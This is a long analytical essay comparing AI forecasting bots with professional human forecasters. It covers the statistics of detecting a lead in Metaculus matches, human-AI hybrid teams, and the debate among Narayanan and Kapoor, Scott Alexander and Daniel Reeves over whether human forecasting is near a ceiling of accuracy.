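Metaculus gave a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring 2026 match, or 3.62 points either side of the average. That margin is enough to calculate how long a decisive match would have to be.

1. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors either side. The standard error was therefore 3.62 / 1.98 = 1.83 points.
2. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the scores on single questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. The standard deviation was therefore 1.83 × √99, or about 18.2 points.
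3. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true lead will produce a significant result 80% of the time (the usual target, called 80% power) if it is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total.
4. For a true lead of one point, the standard error must therefore be 1/2.8 of a point. This requires (2.8 × 18.2)² questions, or about 2,600.

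Metaculus would take almost nine years to collect 2,600 shared questions at a rate of about 100 a season and three seasons a year. Developers would have replaced every bot in the contest long before then.

Doubling the lead would cut the number of questions needed to detect it by three quarters. That number also depends on how much the two teams disagree. Assuming they shared about 100 questions in summer 2026, the standard deviation that season was about 32 points.

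| True lead, in points | Questions needed with spring's variation | Questions needed with summer's variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 650 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 290 | 890 |
| 5 | 100 | 320 |

A one-point lead means putting about 1% more probability on what happened, such as 50.5% where the other side said 50%, and is hardly worth nine years of work. It is reasonable to ask anyone who claims that bots are clearly better to show a five-point lead, which a single season like spring 2026 would probably be enough to detect. That season's interval ended at 2.37, which is already evidence against so large a lead on questions of that kind.

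All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, and many are not. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. If the virus spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it didn't, most would be no. When questions come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, the number needed grows by a factor of

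1 + (m − 1) × r

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and 2,600 questions become about 4,700.

Metaculus dealt with related questions by giving them less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions count as 1.5 independent questions, 64 count as about six, and the 15 mpox questions would count as 3.75. Metaculus admits that the choice of weights is partly subjective. In its first tournament, about 40% of questions had full weight and the rest had between 0.4 and 0.6, so the average was around 0.7. With a similar mix, about 3,700 questions would equal 2,600 independent ones.

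Adding questions doesn't help if one event affects the whole season. If every pair of questions in a season has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error can't fall below 18.2 × √0.01, or 1.8 points, however many questions are added. Detecting a one-point lead would then require more seasons, which is a strong reason to follow Paleka and colleagues' advice to test forecasters over several separate periods.

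Forecasts about AI itself may be an example. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see this as one large mistake affecting many related questions, which would make it much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks.

### Individuals, teams and teams with AI

The right human baseline depends on what the bot would replace. An individual is the fair comparison for someone who would otherwise ask one expert, but an organisation that can afford a panel should care whether the bot beats the panel. A panel is harder to beat. Good Judgment cites randomised trials from its founders' original research project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

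A human panel can also use AI, as Metaculus' Pros did. De Neufville writes that the open question is now how much human supervision a forecasting bot needs. An organisation deciding whether to dismiss its forecasters should compare the bot with those forecasters using the best tools available, because a bot could beat every unaided team and still forecast worse than a team with access to the same bot.

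Evidence that AI improves human forecasts is mixed. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved participants' forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. A smaller recent study suggests that many people would do better to leave the AI alone.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Some teams had access to one of four language models, and others had none. Each team discussed ten live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member then entered a separate forecast. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

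| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |
| People who explored the question together with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

Most people with AI did worse than the AI alone. As a group, people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, and Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to confirm what they already thought.

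The nine people who did well scored higher than the others on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it. Ming concludes that the ability to collaborate matters more than raw ability once a model is available.

Ming calls this a pilot study, and its data has some odd features. She removed one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible because squared errors can't be negative. The 35 people without AI had remarkably similar scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.009, even though different teams answered different questions. Even the weakest model scored 0.071 alone, so it is hard to see why people who mostly adopted the models' answers scored a worse 0.104. Ming also describes the best group as matching or exceeding the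 market, but its average was slightly worse. The study is a reason to test human-AI teams properly, but it doesn't establish how good they are.

A fixed rule for combining judgments would depend less on how people behave. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The rule is then right 82.6% of the time, which beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, at 78.4%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. With people at 70%, the rule beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time.

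The study applied its rule to geopolitical forecasts by 111 people in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 500 people on ForecastBench. It first converted each probability to a yes or a no, so it tests only which side of 50% a forecast falls on, not how good the probability was.

An informative contest would include bots alone, skilled people without AI, and equally skilled people with it. Comparing the bots with the assisted people would show whether human judgment still adds anything. Keeping AI away from the unaided group would be difficult, because most forecasters work from home and an ordinary web search may now return an AI's answer. That group might have to work under supervision, which would make a contest with thousands of questions very expensive.

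### Questions the contests leave out

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, meaning whether an event will happen by a given date. The Metaculus matches do not support that claim, since the Pros were still slightly ahead. Even a decisive win on such questions would not show that bots are better at the kinds of forecasts that matter most to decision-makers.

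Many decisions call for a conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Models also did especially badly on questions about two events in the first ForecastBench round. The probability of B if A happens is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so a forecaster who gives A a 40% chance and both events a 10% chance should give B a 25% chance if A happens.

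Experts at the institute expected AI systems to improve gradually. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark to find out.

Testing conditional forecasts also takes more questions, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, an organiser needs to ask 13,000 questions to get 2,600 usable ones. Asking about both possibilities (if the Democrats win, and if they lose) guarantees one usable answer each time, but most forecasts about unlikely conditions will still go unscored.

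Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a voter or a minister what to do. In a simple example, the economy has a 50% chance of being bad next year, and the opposition wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad again the year after, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct conditional forecast for that second year is a 60% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. A reader might conclude that the opposition harms the economy, even though the election result has no effect on it.

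One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible state of the economy at the time of the election. In the example, the difference between the parties then disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but an AI could forecast them all at only somewhat greater cost. The method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter. At least one company has tried something like it, but there are no studies of how well it works.

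Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. They hope the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting are similar in the game and in the world. They may not be, because the game has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn.

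Long-range forecasts are slow to test because the test takes as long as the period being forecast. Good Judgment notes in its critique of ForecastBench that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus matches cover only a few months. A ten-year test begun today would produce results in 2036, when the bots it tested would no longer be in use. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all modern knowledge from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. That would be a backtest, and the leaks described earlier show how hard it is to remove such knowledge completely.

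The human baseline is also uncertain for long-term questions. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, mentioned in Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. That is impressive, but it covers less than a year. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Astral Codex Ten identifies one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and it tested only people. A bot that outperformed superforecasters on questions about 2050 might be beating people with no special skill at such questions.

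### How the main claims measure up

The table applies the requirements to six claims about AI forecasters and to Metaculus' 2026 matches, which come closest to meeting them. "Partly" covers several shortcomings. For example, most of the 12 chatbots couldn't search the news, and their developers added one statistical test after seeing the data. "Unclear" means the published accounts don't show whether the requirement was met. The trading profit scores poorly because it was never a controlled test of accuracy.

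| | Schoenegger and colleagues' 12 chatbots, 2024 | FiveThirtyNine, 2024 | Alur and colleagues' system, 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute's parity claim, July 2026 | Metaculus bots against Pros, 2026 | Bot's Metaculus Cup win, summer 2026 | Preseen developer's Kalshi profit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Brier score 0.20, humans 0.19 | Brier score 0.0934, humans 0.0952 | Brier score 0.108, humans 0.111 | No significant difference | Pros ahead by 1.25 points, then 0.26 | First place | $35 to $1.94 million |
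| Forecasts recorded before outcomes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same questions, time and information | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human forecasts hidden | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | No | Mostly | Only at first | No |
| Questions chosen by a third party | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Scoring and analysis fixed in advance | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
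| Same adjustments for both sides | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Human baseline | Metaculus tournament crowd | Metaculus crowd | Median superforecaster, 2024 | Median superforecaster, 2024 | Team of ten Pros | Everyone who entered | Other traders |
| All entries reported | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Questions shared with the humans | 31 | 177 | Two ForecastBench rounds | None | 99 in spring | 50 to 60 | Not published |

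## What the results say about a human ceiling in forecasting

The best bots drew roughly level with professional forecasters in 2026, and people disagree about whether they will go much further. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already predicted that they would not. In April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. (They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

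Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where a computer wins because it calculates so fast, and a human partner can do little except defer to it. They think few real-world tasks reward speed this way. They expect much of the error in forecasting to come from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove, and they think people already forecast nearly as well as possible. This matters to their larger argument because they expect AI to be easier to control if it never becomes much more capable than the people who use it.

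They admitted that the prediction was imprecise, since they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If a bot led only because its 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time and the humans' did not, a short program could correct the humans' forecasts. The prediction allows humans to use simple programs, so such a lead probably shouldn't count against the prediction.

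### Avoidable and irreducible error

If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the forecast's expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). A better forecast can reduce only the first term, since the second is irreducible error.

Suppose a government has a 30% chance of falling by June. A perfect forecaster, who says 30%, can still expect to score 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 40% can expect 0.22, so being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled humans are in roughly this position, with error that is still large but mostly irreducible.

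Nobody can observe the true chance that the government will fall, because we see only one outcome. Collecting more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 1,000 questions and 300 of the events happen. If every event really had a 30% chance, the resulting score of 0.21 was the best possible. But the record would look the same if 300 of the events were bound to happen and the other 700 were impossible, and then a better forecaster could have scored 0.

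The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions from ForecastBench's 2024 round, so, luck aside, the irreducible error on those questions was at most 0.083, and it may have been much lower. If someone else with the same information had scored 0.06, that upper bound would drop to 0.06. No score can therefore prove that humans are near the limit, though a better forecaster could refute that claim.

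The true chance also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone with no information about a two-candidate election should say 50% and can expect to score 0.25. Someone with a poll that picks the winner 80% of the time should say 80% or 20%, and can expect 0.16. When officials have counted nearly all the votes, the expected score is close to 0.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate uncertainty that more measurement would remove from uncertainty about how the future will unfold. Their example of the first is an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations settled the question. They put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same group, and nuclear war in the second. Scott Alexander objected in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that an AI catastrophe and a nuclear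 war do not differ in this way. He argued that a god with complete foreknowledge would put either at 0% or 100%, while human forecasters have to judge both without facts that could prove decisive. He accepted that the AI risk is harder to estimate, but regarded this as mostly a difference of degree. In a forecasting contest, the limit on accuracy depends on whether anyone could get the missing information before the deadline.

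Some questions may leave much more room for improvement than others. Alexander later gave the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggested that someone who really understood both AI and economics might be able to work out the answer now, so nearly all of today's error on that question could be avoidable.

### The dispute over the human level

Alexander's main reply in 2025 was that irreducible error exists, but there is no reason to expect it to begin where human ability ends. He doubts that "the human level" exists, because the best forecaster in a village will lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world, and better tools raise the level again. He argues that people would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at superforecaster teams without software in 2020. He compares declaring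 a limit today to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

The history is a good reason to doubt that today's leaders are the best possible, but we can't infer from it how much they could improve. Records can keep falling for decades by small amounts. Jim Hines ran 100 metres in 9.95 seconds in 1968, and Usain Bolt's 9.58 in 2009 was less than 4% faster. The comparison with light is also misleading, because light travels more than 20 million times faster than a sprinter, while a forecaster who scores 0.083 can improve by at most 0.083. Alexander conceded that the room for improvement "may not be very much" and that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen their example well.

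His essay contains better evidence that individual forecasters make avoidable errors. He mentions that on Metaculus the lower quartile of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile was 40%. Whatever the true chance is, two people who give those answers have an average avoidable error of at least 0.014. But the median of the whole crowd could still be close to the true chance, and the prediction is mainly about teams.

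Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that Alexander had mostly not addressed their argument. He had argued that evolution on the savanna did not select people for their Brier scores, but they had never claimed that biology sets the limit. They also did not think irreducible error was fixed. Better polls reduce it, and better training helps people use the polls. AI research might improve that training, so progress in AI could improve human forecasting as well as AI forecasting. Their point was that heavy computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, so expert teams with fairly simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that is possible.

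This makes their reasoning clearer but the prediction harder to test. If every AI tool counts as part of human ability, AI can hardly ever outperform people who use it, except when they make its answers worse. The original wording avoids this problem by allowing only simple tools. If a team copies a leading bot's forecast, that shouldn't count as a success for the humans.

Chess also gives a reason for caution about assuming that humans assisted by computers will stay ahead of computers alone. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which people play with a computer's help. For some years, a good human-computer pair could beat a computer on its own, but the programs improved until the human partner added nothing.

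The claim about computation is easier to check. Metaculus ran eight models at two settings in its spring 2026 tournament, and all eight scored better when they reasoned for longer. But these simple bots were still well behind the Pros, so the extra computation may only have helped them catch up. It would be more informative to test whether longer reasoning still helps a bot that already matches the Pros.

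### Evidence from sports and films

Daniel Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he argues that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather, because small causes grow into large effects. For example, a match between two top teams is close to a coin toss. Knowing which team is at home improves the prediction a little, and news about the players improves it a little more, but almost nothing else does. He expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting within the next few years and not much better than that, though he allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

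His evidence is *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he published with Sharad Goel and others. Some of the researchers were annoyed by the excitement over prediction markets, so they measured how much better the markets were than simpler methods at predicting American football, baseball and film revenues. A poll or a very basic statistical model did almost as well as the markets.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) argues against Reeves's conclusion and reports how much the markets improved on the simple models. The markets' root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, was about 3% smaller for sport and 6% smaller for films, so their average squared error was about 6% and 12% smaller. The sports model used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records. The film model used the number of screens showing the film and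 Google search traffic for it.

Alexander argues that these gains were larger than they look. Adding the teams' records to a model that had only home advantage reduced its error by 0.8 points, and going from that model to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's extra contribution was therefore half as valuable as knowing how good the two teams were. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are presumably points on the scoreboard. The football errors were around 13 to 15 points, while a forecast of 50% for a win is always 50 percentage points out.)

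He also objects that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. People don't want to watch games with predictable results. Goel and his coauthors had anticipated this objection and repeated the football analysis using only games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least nine, which made up 37% of the data. The market's error was 13.0 points and the win-loss model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still less than 4%.

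Alexander is not convinced, because geopolitical questions seem much more predictable than sport. By his figures, sports markets score 0.04 better than a constant forecast of 50%, while Metaculus' Pros score 0.13 better. But these figures measure how much error forecasters have already removed, and the dispute is about how much they could still remove. A constant 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, so the Pros score about 0.12 and could improve by at most that much, while the sports markets could improve by at most 0.21. Part of the Pros' advantage over 50% is also easy to get, since dramatic events usually don't happen and anyone who has noticed this can beat 50%.

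Alexander had an AI system repeat the sports analysis using recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported nearly the same result as in 2010, even though the markets are now far bigger. That would support Reeves, but Alexander couldn't follow the system's reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

The 2010 study compared markets with simple models, and neither forecasts perfectly. If several methods have almost the same error, they may all be close to a common limit, or they may all lack the same information. The first explanation is quite plausible for football, because bettors have had a strong incentive to find anything the simple models miss. It is more of a guess for wars and elections, which the study did not cover.

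### Alexander's estimates of the maximum

In the August essay, Alexander tried to work out how good a forecaster could be. He used a Metaculus skill scale on which GPT-4 scores 0. He estimated that an average person also scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores −20, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He put the best bots at 30, the Pros at 35, and Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He warned that some of these numbers were rough calculations made with help from AI.

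He then supposed that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as an earlier advance had improved on what came before. He tried three advances and converted each result into a forecast on a question with a prediction-market probability of 50%. The first three columns below are his.

| Size of the assumed improvement | Maximum score | AI's average forecast for events that happen | AI's Brier score (market: 0.25) | AI's head-to-head score against the market |
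|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models, 2010 | 56 | 54% | 0.23 | +4 |
| Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 | +6 |
| Computers over the best humans at chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 | +13 |

The last two columns are calculations from his percentages, assuming that the AI is well calibrated and that its forecasts fall equally far above and below 50%. To average 54% on events that happen, it would have to forecast about 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half.

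An improvement from 50% to 54% is thus bigger than it sounds, because it reduces the Brier score by 0.02. Superforecasters led the best AI systems of October 2025 by slightly less, 0.017, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. The gain would be smaller on questions where the market's probability is already near 0% or 100%.

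The second estimate depends heavily on where Samotsvety is placed on the scale. Alexander took the figure of 50 from the team's own account of its record, which he calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. At 50, the team is 15 points ahead of the Pros, and adding another 15 gives his maximum of 65. If the team is placed at 40, its lead shrinks to 5 points and the same method gives a maximum of 45.

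The third estimate has the same weakness and a larger one. Chess programs can now give a top human player a head start of 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros to Samotsvety's score. That gives 95 if Samotsvety scores 50 and 55 if it scores 40. His answer of 85 presumably uses a score between those two.

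The larger weakness is that chess has no irreducible error. Both players can see the whole board, and the result depends only on their moves. Alexander says he uses chess only to learn how close top humans come to perfect play, but that is little evidence of how close they come in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess and forecasting are different in this way.

For the first estimate, it is simpler to apply the 2010 percentages directly to the Pros' Brier score of 0.12. Reducing it by 6% to 12% gives an improvement of 0.007 to 0.014. On ForecastBench, the best model's score improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025. If bots kept improving at that rate after matching the Pros, they would have no room left to improve after about six to eleven months. This is only a rough guide because the two sets of questions differ, but it shows how small a gain like the one in Reeves's study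 would be.

All three estimates also start from the assumption that AI will bring another advance as large as some past one. None of them could have come out at 35, the Pros' level, so they can't be evidence against a ceiling at the human level. Alexander himself says the true figure could be totally different if AI turns out much better or worse than past advances. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

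### Why parity fits both views

FiveThirtyNine's failure in 2024 is not evidence of a ceiling, because the human crowd showed that a lower error was possible. The claim that the bot was superhuman rested on an unsound test, and when Danny Halawi reran the bot on other questions, the crowd did much better.

The near-ties of 2026 also don't settle whether humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, because bots and humans would be about equal for a period in either case. Bots should stop improving once they reach the human level if that level is near the limit, but should keep improving past it if humans are well short. The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that its parity result does not mean ForecastBench is saturated, since the superforecasters' median is only a human reference point and AI may yet exceed it.

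The results also show no sign yet that the bots have stopped improving. The bots scored −1.25 against the Pros in spring and −0.26 in summer. Metaculus had estimated that better models were adding about 0.9 points a month. Over a four-month season, that would have raised the bots' score from −1.25 to about +2.4. The interval for the summer score, roughly −6.5 to 6, is consistent with that gain and with no improvement at all.

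The summer match offers a hint that the bots, the Pros or both were still making avoidable errors. Two forecasters who have the same information and have both found the true chance of an event must give the same forecast. The bots and the Pros scored almost equally that season but apparently disagreed a lot, so they can't both have been at the limit of accuracy. If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by ten percentage points, the average of their forecasts will score only 0.0025 better than either. Some of the disagreement may also have come from one side finding information that the other missed.

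Alur and colleagues applied the same check to markets. Combining their Bridgewater system's forecasts with market prices improved the score from 0.111 to 0.106, which suggests that prices alone were less accurate than public information allowed, though leaked answers might explain some of the gain. Combining the bots' forecasts with the Pros' over several seasons would test the human ceiling more directly than asking which side won.

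If bots do level off near the human score, the cause may be that language models learn from what people write, read the same news and can often see market prices. A bot that copies the crowd will stop improving at the crowd's level even if events are far more predictable than the crowd realises. This may be happening on ForecastBench, where Dominus found no entrant reliably better than the market price. A plateau would be stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view if bots built in very different ways reached it without seeing human forecasts.

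### What "meaningfully" would have to mean

Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful. Statistical significance is too weak a standard, because with enough questions even a lead of a tenth of a point would be significant. They contrast forecasting with chess, where AI can "blow past human performance", which suggests they meant a much larger lead. But if only a lead like the one in chess counted, AI could be clearly and usefully better than any human team without refuting their claim.

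A lead of five head-to-head points over a team of Pros is a reasonable threshold. A bot with that lead could take a set of questions that the Pros all put at 50% and sort them into one group with about a 66% chance and another with about 34%. Many people making decisions would pay for that. The threshold also falls between the first two of Alexander's estimates, +4 and +6. If the true maximum is near +4, bots will end up slightly better than people, and each side will have some grounds for saying it was right. Reeves expects roughly this outcome.

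The results would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if bots beat a human team with simple tools by at least five points on geopolitical questions over several seasons, and if newer models kept extending the lead. The evidence would be especially strong if adding the humans' forecasts no longer improved the bots' forecasts, because the human partner would then be as unnecessary as in chess.

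Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if the lead stayed within a couple of points of zero while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks, and if extra computing and research time stopped helping the bots. If the Pros kept up only by consulting the same bots, they could reasonably cite the result as an example of AI raising human ability, but it would no longer test what a team can do with simple tools.

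In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that the answer would start to become clear within a year and should be decisive after two. That seems realistic. If bots kept gaining 0.9 points a month, they would be about 11 points ahead after a year, a lead large enough to detect easily in a season of 100 questions. If they stayed level with the Pros, a year's matches would provide about 300 shared questions, which would narrow the 95% interval to between two and four points either side of zero and rule out a five-point lead. This assumes that Metaculus keeps holding the matches and the Pros keep taking part. If only half of the questions were geopolitical, the interval for those would be about 40% wider, and a second year might be needed.

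The three sides also disagree about what the answer would show. Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case". If AI forecasting levels off at the standard of the best humans, he thinks AI may do the same in persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it goes far beyond that standard, he thinks people should expect AI to do so in other skills too. Reeves thinks forecasting is a bad test because it leaves so little room for skill. He compares it to judging AI by whether it can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck.

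His objection is strong against a plateau in forecasting, which would be weak evidence about programming or mathematics, where a better answer usually exists. It is weaker against a large AI lead, because Narayanan and Kapoor had picked forecasting as a field unusually resistant to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have played down how much depends on any single prediction. In their September 2025 guide, they described the core of their thesis as an account of how technology affects society, mostly through slow deployment, and said that a sudden breakthrough in AI shouldn't make readers more sceptical of it. *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026, and none has a title about forecasting. If they have answered the parity claims, they did so in an essay on another subject or outside that list. They planned to finish a book-length version of the original essay in late 2026.
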